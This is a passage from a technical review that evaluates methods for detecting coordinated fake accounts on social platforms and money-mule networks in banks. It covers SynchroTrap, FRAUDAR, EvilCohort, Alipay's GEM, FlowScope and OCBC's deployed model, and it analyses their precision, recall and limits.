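| Photo upload | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | 120,000 |
| Login | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |
| Total | | 1,156 | about 2.2 million | over 99% | about 1.9 million |

Facebook's security team measured precision by inspecting random samples of the accounts by hand. Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, so there could be a small error rate behind the three perfect scores. A precision of 99% means that about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts caught through Likes were innocent.

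The 1.9 million new accounts include 284,000 caught through app installations and photo uploads, for which Facebook previously had no dedicated method. For the other three actions, 87% of the accounts were new. Many of Facebook's existing methods looked for abrupt changes in activity, which a group can avoid by keeping each account's activity steady. Analyzing friendships would have found only some of the accounts. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank, which gives low ranks to accounts with few connections to legitimate users, and about 40% of the accounts caught through logins ranked at the bottom. For Likes, app installations and photo uploads, the share was about 15%. Some of the accounts SynchroTrap caught ranked near the top.

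Depending on the action, SynchroTrap caught 5% to 15% of the accounts again after they had passed Facebook's CAPTCHA or text-message challenges. Either the attackers or the real holders had completed the challenges. A real holder who passes regains the account, but malware may remain on their computer.

During SynchroTrap's first 11 weeks of operation, the number of accounts it caught through Likes and follows fell after the first month and then leveled off. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run short of accounts or paused to protect those they had left. As with CopyCatch, the number would also have fallen if attackers had learned to avoid detection.

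### Groups of fewer than 200 accounts

The high precision depends partly on discarding small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts because almost every account in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. Innocent explanations are more common for smaller clusters. Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in *EvilCohort*, which grouped webmail accounts that shared IP addresses. The groups they judged to be false alarms averaged 9 accounts, while the malicious ones averaged at least 370. The researchers suggested that small innocent groups might arise when internet providers keep reassigning addresses among customers.

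Because of the minimum cluster size, the August results contain no evidence about small groups. If a controller had 150 accounts all act in the same minute every day, SynchroTrap would find the cluster and discard it. Groups of that size exist. A LinkedIn talk at @Scale's *Spam Fighting 2016* (2016) estimated that one malicious actor may create "dozens to thousands" of fake accounts. Even in the filtered results, 80% of the campaigns involved fewer than 1,000 accounts.

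A larger group can also stay under the minimum cluster size by splitting up. Suppose a controller divides 1,000 accounts into six teams of at most 167. All the teams like the same Pages, but each team starts more than an hour after the previous one has finished. With a one-hour window, accounts from different teams never match, so no cluster reaches the minimum of 200 accounts. Each Page still gains 1,000 Likes within a day. Other Facebook systems might detect the Page's sudden growth, but SynchroTrap would discard all six clusters.

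### How many accounts it missed

Cao and colleagues did not measure recall. They report that SynchroTrap caught a "fairly large portion" of the accounts that other methods had found, but Facebook kept the exact numbers confidential.

*Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* reports a test of the co-clustering algorithm described in the previous section, but the test gives no reliable estimate of SynchroTrap's precision or recall because the algorithm ignored when the Likes happened. Recall was at least 99% for every farm. Precision was between 86% and 98% for most orders but only 47% for an order from a stealthy farm called BoostLikes, where the algorithm put 588 of 606 ordinary users in the same group as the farm's accounts. The paper presents this result as a limitation of both CopyCatch and SynchroTrap. However, SynchroTrap's rule would not have matched ordinary users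 who liked the same popular Pages as the farm in different months.

Facebook later showed how to measure recall more directly. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that judges an account partly by the properties of the people, groups and devices connected to it. To estimate how many abusive accounts remained on Facebook, reviewers labeled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts each day, whether or not any system had flagged them. In separate tests on hand-labeled accounts, with precision set at 95%, the system's recall was 98% among all accounts on Facebook but only 50% among accounts that had already passed earlier security checks. A recall figure for SynchroTrap would also have depended on whether it included the easy cases that other methods already caught.

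Random labeling works for abuse as a whole but reveals little about any one group. Among 600 million users, a daily sample of 20,000 would include a member of a particular 1,000-account group about once a month. The reviewer would then have one account to examine and no indication that it belonged to a group with 999 others.

### A security limit that hardly limits anyone

Cao and colleagues also considered attackers who know how SynchroTrap works and spread their actions over time. They argued that the system limits the damage even if an attacker has an unlimited number of accounts. For this argument, they considered a single constraint object, such as one IP address, and divided the detection period into w time windows. An account's schedule is the set of windows in which it acts on the object.

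To escape detection in this analysis, two accounts can match on at most a fraction p of each one's actions, where p is less than 1. No schedule can then lie entirely inside another, because all of the smaller schedule's actions would match. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the most schedules possible under that restriction is the binomial coefficient "w choose w/2", where w is the number of windows and w/2 is rounded down if w is odd. This is the number of ways to choose half of the windows.

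With four windows, the limit is 6. The six schedules are windows 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. A seventh account would have to repeat one of these schedules, contain one or lie inside one. For a detection period of one week, however, the limit depends enormously on the length of the window:

| Time window | Full windows in a week | Sperner limit on accounts per object |
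|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 35 |
| 5 hours | 33 | about 1.2 billion |
| 1 hour | 168 | about 2 × 10⁴⁹ |

Even with a five-hour window, the longest in Cao and colleagues' performance tests, the limit on accounts per address is higher than the number of daily users Facebook had. The one-day window gives a strict limit, but it would also match any two people who used the same address on the same days.

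The analysis also sets a stricter condition for escaping detection than SynchroTrap's actual rule does. If one account acts only in window 1 and another acts in all four, the first schedule lies inside the second, but their Jaccard similarity is only 1/4. No two different schedules over four windows have a similarity above 3/4. With a threshold of 0.8, one of the values used in the performance tests, all 15 possible schedules would escape detection instead of 6.

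Attackers may not be able to get near this enormous upper limit, because finding the best arrangement is an unsolved mathematical problem, as Cao and colleagues point out and as with CopyCatch. But random schedules work well. Suppose the time window is one hour, the threshold is 0.4, and a controller runs 10,000 accounts from one address. The controller divides the week into 160 moments, 63 minutes apart, and has each account log in at ten of them, chosen at random. Two accounts would need six logins in common to exceed the threshold, and the chance of that is about 1 in 500,000. Only about 100 of the 50 million pairs would be linked, which is too few to connect a cluster of 200 accounts, since that takes at least 199 links.

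The better argument against spreading out is economic. Cao and colleagues expect it to raise an attacker's costs and reduce the revenue from each campaign. But an attacker who spreads out doesn't necessarily lose money, because one like farm, BoostLikes, could charge two to three times as much as others for Likes that arrived slowly. When researchers placed orders for the like-farm study, BoostLikes charged $190 for 1,000 Likes from US users over 15 days, while three other farms charged between $60 and $95. The other farms delivered in bursts of about two hours. BoostLikes delivered only 621 Likes, at a steady pace that resembled Facebook's own advertising campaigns. A month later, Facebook had closed one of the accounts BoostLikes had used and 73 of those from the other farms, which had delivered about six times as many Likes. Closures are a rough measure of what SynchroTrap caught, because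 it usually led to challenges and removed Likes, and other systems also closed accounts.

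## Can shared targets or machines expose a group when timing does not?

BoostLikes weakened the evidence from timing by delivering its Likes slowly. But its accounts still had to like the Pages that customers had paid for, and someone still had to log in to those accounts from some machine. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers built several methods that look for these traces. Most ignore when an action happened and use only the graph of which account acted on which target, or which account used which machine.

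### Targets that look alike

*Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2016) describes CatchSync, a method that assesses a Twitter account by the kind of accounts it follows. It plots each followed account by follower count and authoritativeness, a score that rises when the account's followers also follow other authoritative accounts. Celebrities score high on both, but a customer who has bought 50,000 followers has low authoritativeness because those followers mostly follow other customers.

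CatchSync divides the chart into cells and treats two targets as alike if they fall in the same cell. It then gives each account two scores:

- Synchronicity is the share of all pairs of the account's targets that are alike.
- Normality is the share of alike pairs when each of the account's targets is paired with every account in the network.

Suppose an account follows 20 others, 18 of them customers in one cell and 2 ordinary users in another. The account's synchronicity is (18² + 2²) ÷ 20², or 0.82, counting each target's pairing with itself. If the customers' cell holds 0.1% of all accounts and the other cell 10%, the account's normality is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.01. A user whose 20 targets are spread evenly over five cells has a synchronicity of 0.2. For each normality there is a lowest possible synchronicity, and CatchSync flags accounts whose distance above that minimum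 exceeds the average distance by more than three standard deviations.

Neither score depends on whether two accounts follow the same targets. Two accounts that work for rival sellers can both score as suspicious, so an investigator has to find out separately which accounts belong to the same group.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues planted five groups of 1,000 to 16,000 followers in artificial networks of one to three million accounts. Each planted account followed 20 of its group's customers. CatchSync's accuracy, the share of accounts it classified correctly, was 99.8% in the smallest network and 95.6% in the largest, while the best competing method reached 82.7% and 75.5%. When half of each planted account's links went to outsiders as camouflage, CatchSync's accuracy fell to between 76% and 79%. This is partly because an account with 10 customers in one cell and 10 outsiders scattered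 over ten others has a synchronicity of only 0.275, close to the ordinary user's 0.2.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, though. The planted accounts made up about 1% of the largest network, so by the usual definition a method that flagged nobody would be about 99% accurate. The test on real accounts has the same problem. Volunteers judged 1,000 Twitter accounts, half of which CatchSync had flagged, and considered 173 suspicious. CatchSync's accuracy was 75.1%, but calling every account normal would have scored 82.7%.

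At least 327 of the 500 flagged accounts therefore looked normal to the volunteers. Jiang and colleagues reply that CatchSync's apparent false positives often belonged to groups that consistently followed the same users, and that ordinary names and profiles misled the volunteers. This is plausible, but it also means the test can't establish CatchSync's precision. *Detecting Suspicious Following Behavior in Multimillion-Node Social Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2014) had reported a recall of 99.2%, but on 7,738 Twitter accounts selected by a crude naming pattern that began with "Buy_". More careful controllers would presumably be harder to catch.

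### Groups too small to register

Spectral methods summarize a huge table of accounts and targets as a small number of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Computing every pattern would take too long, so these methods keep only the strongest, usually fewer than 100. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014), in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, calculated how large a group can be without appearing among the patterns kept.

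If s accounts all follow the same c customers, they form a pattern with a singular value of √(s × c). In a Twitter graph of 41.7 million users, the 50th strongest pattern had a singular value of about 960. A controller could therefore have 960 accounts follow the same 960 customers, or about 92,000 accounts follow the same 10, and stay out of the top 50. In a graph of votes for Wikipedia administrators, 17 users could vote together in 17 elections unnoticed, and 31% of all the elections were decided by 17 votes or fewer.

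Spreading the work over more accounts helps the controller further. If each customer gets s followers from a pool of f accounts, the value is about s√(c/f), where c is the number of customers. If the controller uses 3,840 accounts instead of 960 and still gives each of 960 customers 960 followers, the value falls from 960 to 480.

Shah and colleagues designed fBox to find accounts that the summary leaves out. It reconstructs each account's links from the strongest patterns and compares the result with the actual number of links. The patterns reproduce many of the links of someone who follows famous musicians, but almost none of those in a small, isolated group. Among accounts with the same number of links, fBox flags those with the poorest reconstruction. In tests with planted groups of 100 to 500 accounts, it caught more than 80% of the followers even when half of their links were camouflage.

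On the real Twitter graph, with the cut-off at the lowest 1%, at least 93% of the flagged accounts that the researchers inspected looked suspicious. fBox flagged about 150,000 accounts, none of which were among the 8,211 that a spectral method called SpokEn had found. But a fixed-percentage cut-off flags accounts even in a network without fraud. Shah and colleagues considered recall effectively impossible to calculate, though their data allow a partial estimate. Of 4,025 accounts that Twitter or Google's malware checks had marked as fraudulent, fBox flagged 347, or about 9%.

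### The densest block

A dense subgraph is a set of nodes with far more links among them than the rest of the graph would lead one to expect. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, presented an algorithm that searches for the densest one. For a set S of accounts and targets, it defines density as

g(S) = total weight of the links inside S ÷ number of nodes in S.

The weight of a link is 1 ÷ log(d + 5), where d is the number of links its target has in the whole graph. A link to a target with a million followers therefore counts about 29% as much as a link to one with 50.

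FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose links contribute the least weight. It records the density after each removal and returns the densest set it found.

This set is always at least half as dense as the densest set in the graph, whose density is g*. Every node in the densest set must contribute at least g*, or removing it would raise the density. Just before FRAUDAR first removes a member of that set, every node still present also contributes at least g*, because the algorithm always removes the node that contributes least. Adding up these contributions counts each link twice, once at each end, so the density at that moment is at least g*/2.

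A controller can't lower a group's density in FRAUDAR by having its accounts follow popular singers, because those links fall outside the block and the weights inside it depend only on how many links the group's own targets have. If FRAUDAR instead gave less weight to links from accounts with many links, a controller could lower the density by having its accounts follow more targets outside the block.

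FRAUDAR's guarantee concerns only density, so if a fan community forms the densest block, FRAUDAR may return the fans. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unlikely to detect a fraudulent block that is much less dense than the densest normal one. The toy payment table shows what can go wrong without times. If all links have equal weight, accounts 1, 3 and 5 and their three shared payees have nine payments among six nodes, a density of 1.5. The whole table has 16 payments among ten nodes, a density of 1.6. FRAUDAR would therefore return everyone, even with its discount for popular payees.

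In a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, with 68% of all possible links between them. Hooi and colleagues mixed samples from the block with control accounts and labeled them without knowing which was which. Among the sampled followers, 57% were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of controls with similar follower counts and 12% of random controls. The figure for the sampled followed accounts was 40%.

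Tweets from 41% of the sampled followers advertised one of two follower-buying services, and almost none from the controls did. This ties the block to those services, but real people may have signed up for them, so it doesn't show that one person owned the accounts.

A controller can also make the block less dense by having its accounts share fewer targets. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that *FRAUDAR*, which assumes that a group's accounts share many targets, is vulnerable to this. The approach is still useful in industry. *Dupin* (2025) describes a faster system for finding dense subgraphs, developed with Grab, which needs to search graphs with billions of links within seconds. Links can carry weights based on transaction amounts, so that repeated high-value payments within a small group stand out.

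### Accounts that share machines

Botnet operators can't rely on any one infected computer staying online, so they have several computers log in to the same accounts. Stringhini and colleagues built EvilCohort to detect this overlap. It records which IP addresses accessed each account during a day and links accounts that share addresses, giving more weight to links with more addresses in common. The Louvain method, a community-detection algorithm, then looks for groups of accounts whose links to each other carry more weight than chance would produce. EvilCohort doesn't need data on what the accounts posted, or whether they posted at all.

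To limit false alarms, EvilCohort examines only accounts whose number of IP addresses exceeds a threshold. Stringhini and colleagues tested several thresholds on one day of email from 21.4 million accounts. With a threshold of 2, it caught more than half of the known spamming accounts, and 9.1% of the accounts it flagged were false alarms. With a threshold of 10, false alarms fell to 1.7%, but it caught only about 10% of the known spammers. Simply flagging every account that used 10 or more addresses would have produced 32% false alarms, because many honest people use several devices and networks.

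Stringhini and colleagues chose the minimum of 10 and ran EvilCohort on five months of email. It flagged 1.2 million accounts, and 41% of them had sent nothing that the provider's spam filter caught that day. But they counted a whole group as malicious if at least 10% of its members were known spammers, so the false-alarm rates may be underestimates.

EvilCohort can't find a controller who runs 1,000 accounts from one computer, because each account then has only one address. In the one-day test, 39% of the known spammers fitted this description. Stringhini and colleagues consider these accounts less dangerous, since the provider typically suspended them within a day. SynchroTrap could link them if their logins coincided. A controller could also escape EvilCohort by giving every account its own address, but would then lose the use of a machine whenever the provider closed an account.

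Timing still helped to confirm groups found through shared addresses. Stringhini and colleagues had no list of known offenders when they applied EvilCohort to logins on four social networks, so they checked the 83 groups it found for signs of automation, such as synchronized bursts of logins. They concluded that only five groups resembled ordinary users. One of those five, with 5,727 accounts, showed bursts on top of normal daily activity, which they took as evidence that a botnet and the real owners were both using the accounts.

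### Starting from an account already caught

Google's LEAS, described in *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2016), searches for accounts working with known abusive ones. It builds a graph linking YouTube users who commented on the same videos at about the same time, so it still relies on timing. It explores the graph around each known abusive account with short random walks, then looks for a group that includes that account and has few links to outsiders.

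In August 2015, LEAS found about 24,000 accounts from 955 seeds. About 8,500 of them were found from more than one seed, and reviewers judged all 36 they sampled from this group to be fake. Of 100 sampled accounts found from a single seed, they judged 98 to be fake and were unsure about the other two. Google's reported 98% accuracy comes from that sample, which was drawn only from tightly connected clusters. Li and colleagues suspected that some looser clusters consisted of people commenting in return for rewards.

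They also report that LEAS ran ten times faster than CopyCatch on average, but they took CopyCatch's times from Beutel and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning it. CopyCatch had searched billions of Likes, while LEAS searched a YouTube graph with tens of millions of links, so much of the difference in speed may come from the data. LEAS also cannot find a group unless at least one of its members has already been caught.

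The methods differ in the records they need and in the sizes of group on which researchers have tested them:

| Method | Times? | Labels? | Device data? | Groups tested or found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatchSync | No | No | No | 1,000–16,000 planted accounts |
| fBox | No | No | No | 100–500 planted accounts |
| FRAUDAR | No | No | No | 4,031 followers on Twitter |
| EvilCohort | Only the day | No | IP addresses | Malicious groups averaged at least 370 accounts |
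| LEAS | Yes | Known bad accounts | No | About 25 accounts per seed |

### Similar compared with what?

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns information operations, campaigns that use coordinated accounts to influence public opinion. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) follows a common design. It builds five bipartite graphs that connect accounts to the hashtags, links, texts, images and retweeted accounts they shared. It drops items used by fewer than five accounts and accounts with fewer than five items, then measures how similar the remaining accounts are. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) includes timing in one of its five measures, which counts only retweets made within ten seconds of the original post. Like FRAUDAR, it gives less weight to popular items.

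Researchers then have to decide how much similarity is suspicious. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) describes a rule that treats two users as coordinated if their similarity score is in the top 1%. This rule would flag accounts even if everyone had acted independently. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 500,000 pairs would still be in the top 1%. The paper calls the flagged accounts coordinated but doesn't call them inauthentic, because its data can't show whether they are genuine.

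A null model offers a better comparison. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) describes one that shuffles the links between accounts and items 1,000 times, without changing how many items each account has or how many accounts each item has. If two accounts are rarely as similar in the shuffles as they are in the real data, their activity and the items' popularity probably don't explain the similarity. But with 50 million independent pairs, up to about 50,000 could be more similar than in any of the 1,000 shuffles by chance. Shuffling also breaks up innocent patterns, such as a shared language or an interest in the same news, so these can look like coordination. The paper also tests whether it helps to add the app each account used for posting, a clue somewhat like EvilCohort's shared machines.

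Similarity in accounts' actions may not be enough to separate bots from people. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 human accounts. Over time, the two groups' patterns of actions changed by similar amounts, but the content of the bots' posts changed more.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tests pairs of accounts against several null models and derives limits on which groups can be detected. The limits depend on the sizes of the group and the population and on the strength of the signal. Some groups are too small or too weakly coordinated for any method to detect, and others are detectable in principle but not by an efficient algorithm.

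Their method matched labeled information operations better than earlier results did, but its performance depended on which null model they used. They could almost always find a group of accounts that acted together significantly more than the null model predicted, but they could not tell from the group's density how well the method had recovered the actual operation. This is a serious problem for dense-subgraph methods on social platforms, because even a perfect search for the densest group may miss the accounts with a common controller.

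## How do these methods carry over to bank accounts and mule networks?

Bank records, like Facebook's, list which account acted on which target and when. Most parts of the social-network setting therefore have a financial counterpart, but each counterpart works a little differently.

| Social network | Bank | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Page | Payee | The payee can be another account in the same network, which then pays someone else |
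| Like | Transfer | It has an amount, and the account can repeat it |
| IP address | Device, phone number or postal address | A recruited mule may use their own |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) drew a similar comparison in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection*, which describes a system at the Chinese payments platform Alipay. They used "device" to mean anything accounts can share, such as an IP address, a phone number or even a Facebook Page.

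### Where the comparison breaks down

CopyCatch needs accounts that act on the same targets, but stolen money often moves in chains. Suppose a controller runs five chains at once. In each, a victim pays one mule account, which pays a second, whose holder withdraws the cash. The ten mule accounts may all be active within the same hour, but no two pay the same payee. CopyCatch would find no core of even two accounts. SynchroTrap, with the payee as its constraint object, would give every pair a similarity of 0. If the last account in each chain instead bought cryptocurrency at the same exchange, those five would share a payee, but they would also share it with all the exchange's honest customers.

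A mule account may also make very few transfers for its controller. CopyCatch relies on repetition, and an account that forwards money once has only one payee to compare. A bank could lower m, the required number of shared payees, to 1, but then any payee that enough customers paid in the same time window would form a core with them.

Such payees are common. Thousands of people pay the same electricity company, many of them just after payday, and neighbors may share several billers. FRAUDAR's discount for popular targets would reduce the weight of those payments, but it would not help with the five chains, which have no shared payee.

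Device data can fill some of the gap. A controller who logs in to 50 accounts from three phones creates the kind of overlap that SynchroTrap and EvilCohort detect. But there is no such overlap when a mule gets instructions by text message and makes the transfer from their own phone.

### Shared devices at Alipay

Like Cao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues relied on two weaknesses of attackers: shared devices and short bursts of activity. Alipay had more than 450 million users, but the system focused on the hundreds of thousands of accounts registered each day, because Alipay already had enough information to assess older ones.

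The team's first attempt resembled SynchroTrap. It linked two accounts if they had used the same device, then removed the link if their activity was too different. To compare activity, it counted each account's actions in each of the 24 hours of the day, multiplied the two counts for each hour and added the products. This measure favors bursts. Two accounts that each act five times in the same hour score 25, which is more than the 24 for two accounts that each act once in every hour, even though the second pair is almost five times as active. An account's risk score was the number of accounts in its connected component.

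This worked well for the largest components, one of which had 1,538 accounts, but precision fell quickly as the components got smaller. In one component of 27 accounts, 20 were normal. Facebook had discarded small clusters. Liu and colleagues instead trained a model on accounts that Alipay had labeled after watching them for a long time.

Their model, GEM, is a graph neural network. It computes a list of numbers for each node in a graph from the node's own data and its neighbors' lists. The nodes are accounts and devices, and a link means that the account used the device. An account's own data include its activity in each of the week's 168 hours and about 200 demographic features. The model repeatedly updates each node's list, h:

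new hᵢ = σ(W xᵢ + Σ over device types d of a_d V_d × [sum of old hⱼ over the neighbors j that i reaches by links of type d])

Here xᵢ is node i's own data, a_d is the weight of device type d, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The model learns the weights a_d and the matrices W and V_d from the labeled accounts. GEM repeats the update several times, so information can pass from one account to a phone and from the phone to other accounts. A final formula turns each account's list into a probability that the account is malicious.

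GEM adds up the neighbors' lists, whereas many graph networks average them. With an average, a phone shared by 500 similar accounts would look much like a phone shared by two.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods by F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Over four weeks, the component method scored between 0.50 and 0.58, and GEM's best version scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored between 0.66 and 0.77 when given component sizes and other graph statistics as features. A classifier with labels and more features therefore achieved most of the improvement over the component method without a graph neural network.

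In daily use, Alipay treated the 10,000 new accounts with the highest scores as risky. Its security department reported a precision of more than 98% and found that GEM covered 10% more accounts than the earlier rules. This is strong evidence that most of the highest-scoring accounts were malicious, but it doesn't show how many malicious accounts scored lower.

GEM also begins by removing every account whose devices no other account has used. Liu and colleagues considered these accounts either very low in risk or useless for passing information through the graph. If a controller had given each account its own phone and SIM card, GEM would have removed those accounts.

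### Following money through several accounts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued that dense-subgraph methods such as FRAUDAR consider only single transfers, so they can find the accounts on either side of a dense set of payments but miss money moving from source accounts through middle accounts to destinations. Their method, FlowScope, searches for all three groups together.

For each middle account i, let fᵢ be the smaller and qᵢ the larger of two amounts: the money it received from the sources and the money it sent to the destinations. For a set S of sources, middle accounts and destinations, the score is

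g(S) = Σ over middle accounts i of [fᵢ − λ(qᵢ − fᵢ)] ÷ number of accounts in S.

The amount fᵢ is the most money that could have flowed through the account from the sources to the destinations. The rest of the formula subtracts λ times the money that stayed in the account or came from elsewhere. Li and colleagues set λ to 4. A middle account that receives 100 yuan and sends on 95 contributes 95 − 4 × 5, or 75. A shop that receives 100 yuan from the same sources and pays 60 to the same destinations contributes 60 − 4 × 40, or −100.

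The search works like FRAUDAR's but uses this score instead of density. For longer chains, FlowScope adds a copy of the bank's accounts for each extra layer and tries every chain length up to a limit.

Unlike CopyCatch, FlowScope doesn't use the times of individual actions. The transfers only have to fall within the period the data cover, which was one week in the main test. FlowScope also doesn't need middle accounts to share a payee, since a flow can split and recombine. But its score wouldn't connect five separate chains.

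FlowScope's final score ignores a mule's rent and groceries because it counts only transfers between members of the set. But the search starts with the whole bank in the set, and at that stage this spending can make a mule account look unbalanced, so FlowScope may remove it too early. The method's mathematical guarantee therefore weakens as the accounts exchange more money with outsiders. Li and colleagues assume that launderers keep such transfers small to save costs, which is less convincing for an account that its holder uses every day.

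The main test of FlowScope used 44 million links between 6.1 million accounts from an anonymous bank. The bank had labeled one real laundering group, with 4 sources, 12 middle accounts and 2 destinations. FlowScope was the only method tested that found exactly those accounts. When the researchers reduced the amount of dirty money, FlowScope could match the other methods' accuracy with about 10% less of it.

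This group was unusually conspicuous, though, because one middle account alone received and passed on about 452 million yuan. Tests with planted groups suggest that the amount a group must move to be detected depends on how much other money is moving. In the large bank's data, a planted group with 7 sources, 5 middle accounts and 3 destinations had to move $76 million for FlowScope to reach an F1 score of 0.9, and $122 million for the best competitor to do so. In a Czech dataset with only about 11,000 accounts, $240,000 was enough. A ring that moves a few thousand dollars through a large bank would probably not stand out.

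Lawful businesses can produce dense flows too. A company that transfers its branches' balances to a central account every evening would match the pattern closely. Its accounts do have a common controller, but the transfers are legal.

### Turning a bank's tables into a graph

Most public data for this research has been synthetic, drawn from cryptocurrency, or about other crimes. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), a subsidiary of India's central bank, has now released five years of retail banking records with about 400 million transactions. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) uses these records to test several ways of finding mule accounts. After exclusions, the dataset had 94,063 labeled accounts, of which investigators had confirmed 2,488 (2.6%) as mules.

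Ahmad and Deodhar derived their graph from the tables in a bank's database rather than designing it by hand. These tables refer to one another. For example, a row in the transaction table names an account and a counterparty. The researchers turned each row into a node and each reference into a link, which produced seven kinds of node: accounts, transactions, customers, counterparties, branches, addresses and PIN codes (India's postal codes).

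Two accounts with the same address are two links apart in this graph. Two accounts that paid the same counterparty are four links apart, because the path goes from the first account through its transaction, the counterparty and the other transaction to the second account. The researchers' own model, a graph neural network called HeteroGraphSAGE, uses only data within three links of the account it is scoring. It can therefore use other payments to the same counterparty, including their times, but not the accounts that made them. This means it never has all the data on a group of accounts that repeatedly pay the same payees together, which is the pattern CopyCatch detects.

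The data also lack IP addresses, which Ahmad and Deodhar dropped because 66% of the entries were empty and the rest were almost all different. Many accounts share counterparties, though. The data contain about 238 million transactions but only about 105,000 counterparties, an average of about 2,300 transactions each, so a shared counterparty is weak evidence of common control by itself.

### Why the model must not see what happened after the flag

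When a bank identifies a mule, it may freeze the account, which stops payments. A model given data from after the freeze could score well by detecting the bank's reaction, but it would be useless for finding mules the bank had missed. Ahmad and Deodhar therefore removed columns such as account status and freeze dates, and gave every account its own cutoff date. For a mule, the model receives only records up to one day before the account was flagged. The same cutoff applies to information about the account's neighbors.

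An innocent account has no flag date, so the researchers set its cutoff at one day before its last transaction. They acknowledge that this is a choice, and it could make the test easier. An innocent account's visible history always ends shortly before another transaction, while a mule may have been quiet for weeks before the bank flagged it. The model receives the time between each record and the cutoff, so it could learn this difference, which has nothing to do with laundering. Ahmad and Deodhar recommend choosing a cutoff that doesn't depend on the account's own activity.

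They compared their model with another graph network, RelGNN, and three kinds of gradient-boosted trees. The trees received 58 features for each account, such as the number and size of its transactions, but no information about accounts linked to it. All five models had the same cutoffs. The test set contained 14,110 accounts that the models had not seen in training, including 373 mules:

| Model | Mules found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Mules in top 100 | Mules in top 500 |
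|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeteroGraphSAGE | 337 | 68 | 83% | 90% | 92 | 340 |
| RelGNN | 295 | 76 | 80% | 79% | 96 | 338 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 236 | 88 | 73% | 63% | 99 | 281 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 222 | 58 | 79% | 60% | 98 | 282 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 229 | 98 | 70% | 61% | 96 | 281 |

The best model for a bank depends on how many accounts its staff can review. If they can review only 100, the tree models do as well as the graph networks or slightly better. If they can review 500, the graph networks find almost 60 more mules.

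Ahmad and Deodhar think the graph models probably gain from shared identifiers, activity around the account and the order of events, but their comparison doesn't separate these causes. The graph models' advantage also depends heavily on how much of the graph they see. When Ahmad and Deodhar's model sampled fewer records two and three links from the account, its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall, fell from 0.815 to 0.746. This removed most of its advantage over the best tree-based model, which scored 0.733.

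With the same recall and false positive rate, the model's precision would also be lower where mules are rarer, at about 15% if they made up 1 account in 1,000.

The labels limit what any of these scores can show. Every account without a confirmed investigation is labeled innocent, so if investigators have missed a whole ring, the model learns to treat its behavior as normal. In the test, a correct alert about that ring would count as a false alarm.

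### A bank that uses 280 features per customer

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Singaporean bank OCBC has deployed. It runs LightGBM, one of the tree methods in the RBIH comparison, on 280 features per customer. These include ratios of incoming to outgoing money over periods from 7 to 180 days, recent activity compared with the longer-term level, and the number of channels the customer uses. A language model then turns the ten features that most influenced a score into a short explanation for the analyst.

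The team didn't use a full transaction graph because banks often can't assemble one from data held in separate systems and institutions. The features still include some information about connections, such as the number of connected customers the bank has reported for suspicious transactions. But a count doesn't identify those customers, so two people who are each connected to three of them get the same value whether they're connected to the same three or to six different ones.

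During a month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% for the bank's previous rules. The number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules would have roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. In a separate test on past cases, precision was 91% and recall 82%. That test included only cases that analysts had reviewed, so the recall figure leaves out any mules among the rest. Analysts can investigate about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases the system scores each week.

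OCBC's choice of trees makes sense with so few reviews, since trees did best in the first 100 alerts in the RBIH test. The two studies' precision figures are not directly comparable because OCBC's test cases had already been selected for review.

The three most influential features in OCBC's model were the customer's age, the number of accounts they had opened and the time since they opened the latest one. Older customers tended to score higher, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they are more vulnerable to recruitment. These features can help a bank find people recruited by criminals, but they provide little information about who recruited them.

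### What officials have disclosed about MuleHunter.AI

RBIH also developed MuleHunter.AI, which Indian banks use to find mule accounts. BOOM's *RBI Leans On AI For Smarter Regulation And Fraud Control* describes it as a supervised machine-learning tool. Moneycontrol's *RBI's fraud detection tool MuleHunter AI expands reach* listed five banks using it in 2025. By the end of March 2026 there were 26, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Large-Ticket Frauds Drive Sharp Rise in Bank Fraud Value Despite Fewer Cases* (2026), which draws on the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) annual report. In July, India's finance ministry told parliament that the number had reached 29.

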